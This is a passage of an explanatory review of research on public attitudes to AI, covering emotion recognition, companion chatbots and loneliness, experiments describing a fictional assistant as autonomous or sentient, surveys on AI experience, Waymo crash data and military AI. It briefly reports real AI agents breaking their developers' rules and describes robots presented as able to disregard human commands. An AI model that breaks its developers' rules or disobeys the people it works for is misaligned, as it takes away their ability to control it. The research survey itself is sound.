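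In their next experiment, which left out appearance, 45 people read about a supercomputer that could feel emotions, could plan and act for itself, or was just very powerful. The one with feelings unnerved people most. In a third experiment, people found a man described as unable to feel more unnerving than a normal man or one who could not plan. So people may be reacting to a mismatch with what they expect, since they think of feeling as basic to humans and absent from machines.

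*Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) tested how people react to machines that seem to understand emotion. Ninety-two people watched two digital characters have an emotional conversation in virtual reality. The researchers told them different things about whether people or a computer controlled the characters, and whether the conversation was scripted or spontaneous. Participants found the scene eeriest when they believed a computer controlled the characters and the conversation was spontaneous. Everyone saw the same scene, so the characters' appearance can't explain the difference. But with about 23 people in each group, the experiment is too small to estimate the effect precisely.

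By this account, an AI care worker should become more disturbing as it gets better at empathy. Dong, Conway and colleagues predicted the opposite in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about six jobs: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative someone should be to do each job well. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential", and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

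For each person and job, the researchers then counted how many of the eight traits the person thought AI could supply well enough. Suppose someone thinks a care worker's warmth should be 90 and a journalist's 30, and that AI could reach 40. AI would then count as warm enough for journalism but not for care work. As the researchers had predicted, people were less afraid when they thought AI met more of a job's requirements.

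Between individuals, the effect was tiny. Each extra trait that AI could supply went with about one point less fear, so the difference between none and all eight would be only about 8 points out of 100. The number of traits explained 0.4 percent of the variation in fear between individuals, but 40 percent when the researchers compared the average answers for each job in each country. Averaging removes much of the difference between individuals, such as one person's habit of choosing high numbers, but anything else that distinguishes judges from journalists can then contribute to the result. The figure fell to 15 percent once the analysis allowed for general differences between the jobs. The researchers had planned the comparison between individuals in advance, but the comparison of averages was exploratory.

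Fear of AI seems to depend more on how much a job demands than on what people think AI has or lacks. In the comparison of averages, the traits people required for a job explained 28.5 percent of the variation in fear on their own, while the traits they thought AI could have explained almost none. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and people reported more fear of them than the researchers' model predicted. As in the German survey, people may object to a machine having power over individuals, whatever its character.

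The two explanations can both be true, because they are about different reactions. Gray and Wegner, and Stein and Ohler, measured how eerie a machine seems, while Dong and colleagues measured fear of putting it in a job. A man might find an empathetic robot creepy and still prefer it to a cold one for looking after his mother. There is a hint of both effects in the survey of occupations. When the researchers put the required traits, AI's potential and the number of matches into one analysis, more matches went with less fear, but a higher opinion of AI's potential went with very slightly more fear. However, the traits included competence and intelligence as well as warmth, and the number of matches is calculated from the other two ratings, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

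A better test would vary both whether the same AI is described as having feelings and whether its job calls for them. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues helps somewhat because its participants talked to a real system. They liked a moderately warm model best and reacted less well to the warmest version. This is consistent with people wanting some human qualities in a machine but being put off by too many, although the participants rated how likeable and engaging the models were, not how eerie.

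### Whether a face shows what someone feels

Emotion scientists raise a more basic objection, that reading feelings from faces may not work. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than a thousand papers and concluded that a facial movement such as a scowl is not a dependable sign of one particular emotion. Software could detect anger from scowls only if angry people scowled most of the time and other people rarely did. Barrett has said that angry people scowl less than 30 percent of the time on average, and people also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache.

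In an invented example, an office camera checks 10,000 moments, detects every scowl and labels each one as anger. Workers are angry in 500 of those moments and scowl in 30 percent of them, which gives 150 angry scowls. They also scowl in 5 percent of the 9,500 moments when they are not angry, which gives another 475. Only 150 of the 625 scowls, or 24 percent, come from someone who is angry, and the camera misses the 350 angry moments without a scowl. A sharper camera would not reduce these errors, because they come from the weak link between scowling and anger.

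Other researchers think faces are more informative than this. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tend to occur in the same kinds of situation around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not random or purely local. But the pattern may still be too weak to show what a particular employee feels at a given moment, and the study did not check what the people in the videos felt. Software that also uses information about the situation and what the person is saying would avoid part of Barrett's objection.

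Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when both groups smiled equally. Microsoft, which made one of the systems, withdrew its public feature for inferring emotions from faces in 2022, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are. The European Union has since banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

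The public and many scientists who study emotion oppose emotion recognition at work, but perhaps for different reasons. The scientists doubt that the software can tell what a worker feels. A worker may object because she thinks it can, and considers her feelings private. More accurate software would address the scientists' objection but strengthen hers. The Pew survey doesn't show how many people object for this reason.

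With personal data, experts worry mainly that the technology does work. Results like the one from Facebook Likes may explain why AI that "knows everything about me" alarmed the AI researchers in the German survey. Face recognition in public places is worrying whether or not it works, because an accurate system lets the police follow anyone through a city and an inaccurate one can send them after the wrong person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people in some demographic groups than in others. The best algorithms had much smaller differences.

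### Companions and loneliness

Half of Americans expect AI to make relationships worse. For AI companions, that opinion can be compared with trials and long-term studies. The most favorable evidence comes from short experiments. In one set by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, covered in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with another person did.

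The benefit has been harder to find in trials that last for weeks. A team at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) puts the reduction at around 9 percent, against 2 percent for both Sam and the journal. Sam did improve students' mood, and its messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot never requires. The result may not apply to housebound pensioners, because students meet new people all the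 time.

Another trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The largest trial is more worrying. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and compared them with 1,506 others who talked to one only once. The daily conversations had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health. At first, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking models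 were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were more likely to want an AI companion in future. The researchers compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. This is at most an early sign of dependence, since the 6-point difference is modest and four weeks is a short time.

Heavy users tend to be worse off, but it isn't clear that the chatbot is the cause. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who used it longer ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after allowing for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having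 a bad month may talk more. The first version of the paper also reported somewhat different effects for voice and text, but the later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Studies that follow people for longer can test whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. This effect was not significant on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The study therefore gives stronger evidence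 that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse. The researchers urged caution because their analysis was exploratory, but The Star ran a headline saying that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two steps gives an indirect link between intensity of use and well-being of about -0.17 × 0.14 = -0.02. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route, which is too little to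 notice. The measures of chatbot use, time with others and later well-being also all come from the second survey, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from company and turned to chatbots.

A small average effect could hide larger effects on some people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the same group's earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Intense use was linked to low well-being mainly among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, and most strongly among those who had come for companionship. Other intense users, who found their chats meaningful or took pride in them, reported high well-being. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier, and the researchers could not say why.

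These studies give some support to the public's pessimism about companions, but much less than the Pew figures might suggest. Several weeks of use did not make people less lonely, and there are signs that users become attached to companions and spend less time with other people. None of the trials showed that companions seriously damage most users' relationships. The researchers are concerned partly because people become attached to companions and partly because the attachment brings no lasting relief.

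These trials are too small to test the fear that a companion could drive a vulnerable person to suicide. Families have already sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. If such a harm affected one user in 10,000, the expected number of cases in a trial with 2,028 participants would be 0.2, so there would probably be none, but there would be about 10,000 cases among 100 million users.

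## Experiments that describe the same AI as autonomous or as feeling

Gray and Wegner's participants found a supercomputer with feelings more unnerving than one that could act for itself. But that experiment was small, and finding a machine unnerving is different from thinking it dangerous. Larger experiments have since tested whether autonomy or feeling makes people see AI as harmful.

An ordinary survey can't show whether a single trait, such as autonomy, makes an AI seem threatening, because the AI systems people have in mind combine many traits. Suppose people fear an AI manager more than an AI translator. The manager works with less supervision, but it also has power over people and may seem cleverer. Any of these could explain the difference. Comparing people who think AI is autonomous with people who don't has a similar problem, since the two groups may also differ in how much they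 trust technology companies or how many films about robots they have seen.

Researchers can write two descriptions of one AI that differ in a single feature and randomly assign people to read one of them. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly similar, so if one group sees more danger, the description is the likely cause. If the descriptions differ in several ways, researchers can't tell which difference mattered. This was a problem in one experiment in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, where the prompts that presented an AI as more humanlike also differed in emotion, communication, adaptability and expected performance.

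### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults. The researchers preregistered all four, putting their predictions and planned analyses on record in advance. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

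The researchers first ran three pilot studies of 374 people to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. People associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control. They associated sentience mainly with feeling and awareness, but also with free will and humanlike intelligence, so the everyday idea of a sentient machine includes some autonomy.

In the main experiments, all participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. The descriptions came in matched pairs, each with seven statements and a short example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. When the breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on and abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The Corion without autonomy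 stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion has moods, emotions and "unlimited sensing capacities". It felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the Corion without sentience felt nothing.

All participants then read the same story about Corion's working day, in which the boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop. Afterwards they rated how much autonomy, sentience and mind Corion has, and answered questions about AI in general. Three questions, such as whether robots and AIs may harm future generations, measured perceived harm on a scale from 1 to 7. Three others measured support for banning advanced AI, including sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans. The researchers also asked whether AIs deserve respect and fair treatment.

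### Autonomy raised perceived harm each time

In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two descriptions of Corion that differed only in its autonomy. Those who read about the autonomous version rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 in the other group, so the descriptions worked. They also rated AI in general about half a point more harmful on the seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28), but support for bans hardly differed between the groups.

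Experiment 2, with 256 participants, varied only sentience. Describing Corion as able to feel raised perceived harm by about half a point (*d* = 0.32) and also raised support for bans (*d* = 0.30). On this evidence, people seemed to find an AI's ability to feel at least as threatening as its autonomy.

In Experiment 3, each of 741 people read about a Corion with autonomy, sentience, both or neither. Autonomy raised perceived harm again, but sentience had almost no effect on it and slightly lowered support for bans. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people and removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case they had confused readers. Autonomy raised perceived harm for the third time, while sentience changed neither perceived harm nor support for bans.

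For these last two experiments Pauketat and colleagues report *F* values, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within them. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ people in the two groups, the conversion to an effect size is approximately

*d* = √(*F* × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

For autonomy and perceived harm, this gives √(10.44 × (1/373 + 1/368)) ≈ 0.24 in Experiment 3 and √(4.10 × (1/726 + 1/725)) ≈ 0.11 in Experiment 4.

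| Experiment | People | Autonomy on perceived harm | Sentience on perceived harm | Autonomy on support for bans | Sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | not varied | no clear effect | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | +0.32 | not varied | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | -0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

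These effects are small. With a *d* of 0.11, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous description would give a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other description about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the descriptions had the same effect. The largest experiment found the smallest effect. Pooling the three results, with more weight for larger samples, gives a *d* of about 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.08. The same calculation for sentience gives 0.08 at most. The evidence that autonomy makes AI seem more harmful is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it does so more than sentience does is weaker.

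Describing Corion as sentient had a larger effect than describing it as autonomous on most other measures, especially on how much mind people saw in it. Both descriptions made people more likely to say that AIs deserve decent treatment. The same description can therefore make AI seem both more dangerous and more deserving of respect.

### Why sentience seemed threatening only once

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who hear that an AI is sentient also assume it is autonomous, and that the assumed autonomy is what worries them. The ratings of Corion support this. In Experiment 2, participants were not told whether Corion could act for itself, and those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy 37 points higher than the others did (*d* = 1.64). In Experiments 3 and 4, participants were told whether it could, and sentience raised perceived autonomy much less (*d* of about 0.4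 in both, by the same conversion). The effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the result. In Experiment 1, the autonomous description raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and perceived harm by 0.48 points. At that rate, a 37-point rise in perceived autonomy would add about 0.28 points of perceived harm, roughly half the increase in Experiment 2. Both samples were small, so the true share could be much larger or smaller.

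The researchers also point out that they ran Experiment 3 after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI had changed. Experiment 4 came later still, so it could not rule out the change in coverage as an explanation. If Experiment 2 were repeated now, and describing Corion as able to feel still raised perceived harm when its autonomy was left open, that explanation would be unlikely.

### Fear without support for bans

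Autonomy raised perceived harm without raising support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI were also more in favor of bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). If support for bans rose in proportion to these correlations, the expected effects would be only about 0.14, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three experiments that varied autonomy, which would be hard to detect. The questions about bans also didn't closely match the AI that people had read about. Someone alarmed by an assistant that sets its own goals may want rules for such assistants without changing their opinion of AI-enhanced humans. The experiments therefore don't rule out that fear of autonomy affects what people want governments to do.

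Participants also read about Corion but were asked about harm from AI in general. Most probably already had a view of AI, which one page about a fictional assistant could shift only a little. Their fear of Corion itself may have changed more. Corion's independence was also mild, since it neglected its calculations to read about the weather, whereas some real AI agents have broken their developers' rules. The sentient Corion's "unlimited sensing capacities" may have suggested surveillance to some readers. All the participants were Americans recruited through one online platform, and on average they described themselves as somewhat liberal, so the effects might differ elsewhere.

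Outside experiments, people rarely read a list of an AI's capacities, but they often read articles that describe AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether that language affects people's opinions by giving 718 US adults several pages to read. One version, for example, mentioned how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and another replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on whether people expected humans to lose control of AI, or on nearly all the other opinions measured.

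A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing, though the evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was inconclusive. A text's claims about AI probably matter more than whether its verbs make AI sound human, at least after a single reading.

### Robots that can refuse an order

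Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their harm questions did not separate realistic threats from symbolic ones. An earlier experiment by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), *Can we control it?*, separated the two. They showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

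Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to safety and jobs and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to account for this opposition statistically, and the threat to safety and jobs was often the stronger factor. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the video's effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a video but could not assign them a feeling of threat. People who had come to dislike robots may have reported more threat as a result.

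Opposition to research rose in this experiment, while support for bans did not change when Corion was autonomous. This may be because the question here was about robotics, the technology viewers had just seen, or because these robots could disobey. A later German experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, asked 163 university students to imagine living with VIVA, a home robot the height of a schoolchild. In one version, VIVA waited for commands. In the other, it proposed activities and drove to its charging station when it chose, but still asked before playing music.

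Students who read about the more autonomous VIVA listed no more drawbacks than those who read about the less autonomous version, and they liked the robot slightly better (5.2 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). They also reported somewhat more mixed feelings, but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for their comfort with technology. The experiment was a weak test of autonomy because the students rated the two versions as almost equally autonomous (4.6 and 4.2 out of 7). Still, the results are consistent with people objecting more to a machine that can overrule them than to one that takes the initiative. A better test would vary initiative and obedience separately.

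When the students listed drawbacks of having VIVA at home, they mentioned privacy and data security 143 times, but realistic threats, such as the danger of the robot becoming autonomous, only 22 times.

Features other than autonomy can also make robots threatening. In an experiment by Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues, people saw robots as more threatening after watching a video of a humanlike robot that could supposedly outperform humans. People may also adjust their idea of what makes humans special. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues conclude from three experiments with 920 people that seeing robots as able to act for themselves makes this ability seem less important to being human. If so, the symbolic threat from autonomous machines could fade as people get used to them, even if the machines remained just as dangerous.

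### What the public and AI researchers believe about AI experience

Participants in the Corion experiments were told what the AI could feel, but in everyday life people have to decide for themselves, and many are unsure. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults thought that some AI was already sentient. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

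*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to a representative sample of 825 US adults and to 582 experts who had published at leading AI conferences. These experts knew how AI systems work but had not necessarily studied consciousness. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain.

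| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI had experiences in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Median chance that it will by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Median chance that it will by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Median chance that it never will | 25% | 10% |
| Agreed that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without | 59% | 46% |
| Agreed that developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |

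The two groups' forecasts are close, with no significant difference in when they expect AI to have experiences. Forecasts within each group vary widely, which the medians don't show. The AI researchers' average for 2024 was 12 percent, far above their median of 1 percent, because a minority thought it quite likely that AI already had experiences.

The public and the AI researchers differed more over how subjective experience would affect an AI. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most of the AI researchers thought required it. The public seems to connect feeling with ability, much as Corion's readers connected feeling with autonomy. This may be one reason more of the public thought an AI with experiences would be more dangerous.

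The public also wanted more caution than AI researchers did, but support for a ban varied between surveys. In 2023, 69 percent of Anthis and colleagues' respondents supported banning sentient AI. A year later, only 31 percent of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41 percent disagreed, compared with 66 percent of the AI researchers. Opinion may have changed in a year, but differences in wording and answer options are at least as likely to explain the gap. The gap and the inconsistent effect of sentience on support for bans in the Corion experiments suggest that many people have no settled view on banning sentient AI.

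Beliefs about AI experience can be judged only against other opinions. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle whether an AI has experiences, since researchers still disagree about some human cases, such as patients with disorders of consciousness. People who have studied the question closely also disagree. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes an assessment in which neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but it also cites two philosophers who argue that some AI agents may already qualify if one leading theory of consciousness is correct.

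The same paper reports a survey of 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting, whose median estimate was a 20 percent chance that someone creates a digital mind by 2030. Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and AI researchers when the chance of AI having experiences would reach 10 percent, and the median answer from both groups was 2030. The specialists' higher estimate could reflect better knowledge, but people who already think digital minds are likely may also be more inclined to study them.

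## Driverless cars and autonomous weapons

The fictional assistant in the Corion experiments could set its own goals, but it operated only on a computer. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons act on their own in the physical world and can kill people. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, so researchers can compare the cars with human drivers. Armies publish no comparable figures for weapons that select their own targets.

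### Fear of riding and fear of sharing the road

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71 percent expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, and 7 percent expected to be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

People are about as nervous around driverless cars as they are riding in them. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, asked how safe they would feel in several situations with and without driverless cars.

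| Would feel somewhat or very unsafe as ... | With driverless cars | With human drivers only |
|---|---|---|
| a passenger | 61% | 12% |
| a pedestrian in a city | 62% | 26% |
| a driver in a city | 58% | 21% |

People outside the United States are also uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy.

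Fear has not faded steadily as the technology has spread. According to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis over those six years but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Malfunction was their most common concern at every level of automation. Neiss reports that 666 US adults polled in April 2026 were most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits are low and least comfortable on snow or ice. These answers suggest that people are thinking about what could go wrong, not just reacting to the absence of a driver.

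### People who have ridden in one

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much less afraid of them. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 72 percent of those who had ridden in a driverless car would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. In the Pew survey, which used a stricter measure, 40 percent of past riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else.

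Riding may reduce fear, but people who are already relaxed about the technology are also more likely to try it. Only 7 percent of Batur and Pendyala's respondents had ridden in a driverless car. If riding had no effect on comfort, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride to produce the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. A difference that large is possible, since people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 64, so the effect of a ride is unclear. A trial that offered free rides to a random half of a group of nervous volunteers would measure it better.

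Living near driverless cars does not seem to be enough to make people trust them. Los Angeles has one of the largest driverless taxi services in the world, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed were skeptical of the cars' safety. Only 5 percent had used a driverless taxi service.

Three quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation, but just as likely to want these safeguards.

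### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Most of the evidence on safety comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

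To make such an estimate, researchers need a crash rate for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divided the number of police-recorded crashes by state estimates of miles driven, counting only vehicle types, road types and locations that matched Waymo's driving. Multiplying this rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's own crashes come from its reports to the federal regulator, and Waymo (2026) counts them regardless of fault.

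Waymo gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided. Dividing the second by the first gives the approximate totals.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,030 | 190 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The first two reductions rest on enough crashes to be fairly precise, but the third rests on only about three, so the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Deaths are rarer still. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few to show whether its cars are better at avoiding fatal crashes.

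Waymo has an interest in the result, so independent evidence is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, because people often don't report minor ones. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

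The advantage varied by city. Claims Journal (2026) puts the Waymo mileage in the institute's study at 50 million. It reports that the crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable, and argues that human drivers are too low a standard in any case. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a careful, sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

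The 82 percent figure also does not show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, because the company uses human crash rates for surface streets. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company said there were no collisions or injuries. It also issued safety recalls that month.

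### What the public is wrong about

YouGov asked respondents whether a driverless car or a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in. Sixty-five percent chose the average person and 7 percent chose the driverless car. The 65 percent were almost certainly wrong if they were thinking of Waymo in Phoenix. Seventy-two percent also thought a car they drove themselves would be safer than a driverless one. Some of them may be right, but a driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's, and far fewer than 72 percent of drivers can be that good.

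However, the question did not mention Waymo, and the company's results don't necessarily apply to other companies' cars or to driving in heavy snow. The public was also less certain about the future. When YouGov asked how widespread use of driverless cars would affect the number of people killed or injured on the roads, 34 percent expected an increase, 21 percent expected a decrease and 29 percent were not sure. British opinion may be similar, since YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

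#### Rare failures

A low average crash rate does not rule out a rare disaster. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so they can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes separately. The cars that drove into the freeway closure show how this might happen. In the YouGov survey, 59 percent named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and 53 percent named difficulty with unexpected situations.

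Past mileage puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of failures that have never happened. A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in *n*. For 271 million miles, that is about one event per 90 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles from April through June 2026, so a failure at that rate would occur roughly every five months.

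Software faults would have had to cause about 841 more injury crashes over the same period to cancel out Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. Someone who knows this could still reasonably find a single failure that injures fifty people more frightening than fifty separate crashes, just as people in the psychometric studies dreaded nuclear accidents more than car accidents. But the possibility of such a failure does not make today's driverless cars more dangerous than human drivers on average.

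#### Blame and consent

Some people also worry about who is responsible when a driverless car crashes, which crash rates don't measure. When a person runs a red light, the police know whom to charge, but when a driverless car does, the responsibility could lie with the company that runs it, the supplier of a sensor or the engineers who approved an update. Forty percent of YouGov's respondents named confusion about liability as a disadvantage. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports a similar concern in Texas, where people polled supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

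Driverless taxis affect cyclists and pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, have not chosen to use them. Only 22 percent of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. In the YouGov survey, 51 percent opposed allowing driverless taxis in their city or town, and 31 percent supported it. Cyclists never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and they would benefit as much as anyone from fewer crashes. But crash statistics cannot settle whether residents should get a vote on driverless taxis.

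Some opposition to driverless cars is about jobs rather than safety. Americans cited the loss of drivers' jobs as often as malfunctions, and *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are Britons' greatest fear about the cars. A perfect safety record would make those losses more likely, because more companies would buy the cars.

### Six military uses of AI

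Opposition to autonomous weapons is also narrower than a general fear of machines. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The researchers chose uses that differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

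| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Analyzes satellite images to find supply routes | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Acts with a human in the loop | Recommends evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

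In every country, people found the three lethal uses less appropriate on average than the other three, and the weapon that kills without human intervention was the least popular. Giving the AI more independence lowered support much more when the use was lethal.

Even so, the public did not clearly reject the autonomous weapon. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Average ratings in the other eight countries were neutral or mildly favorable. The wording of the question may have raised the ratings, because it described the weapon as a "defense system". Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have influenced the ratings more if the question had described an offensive weapon.

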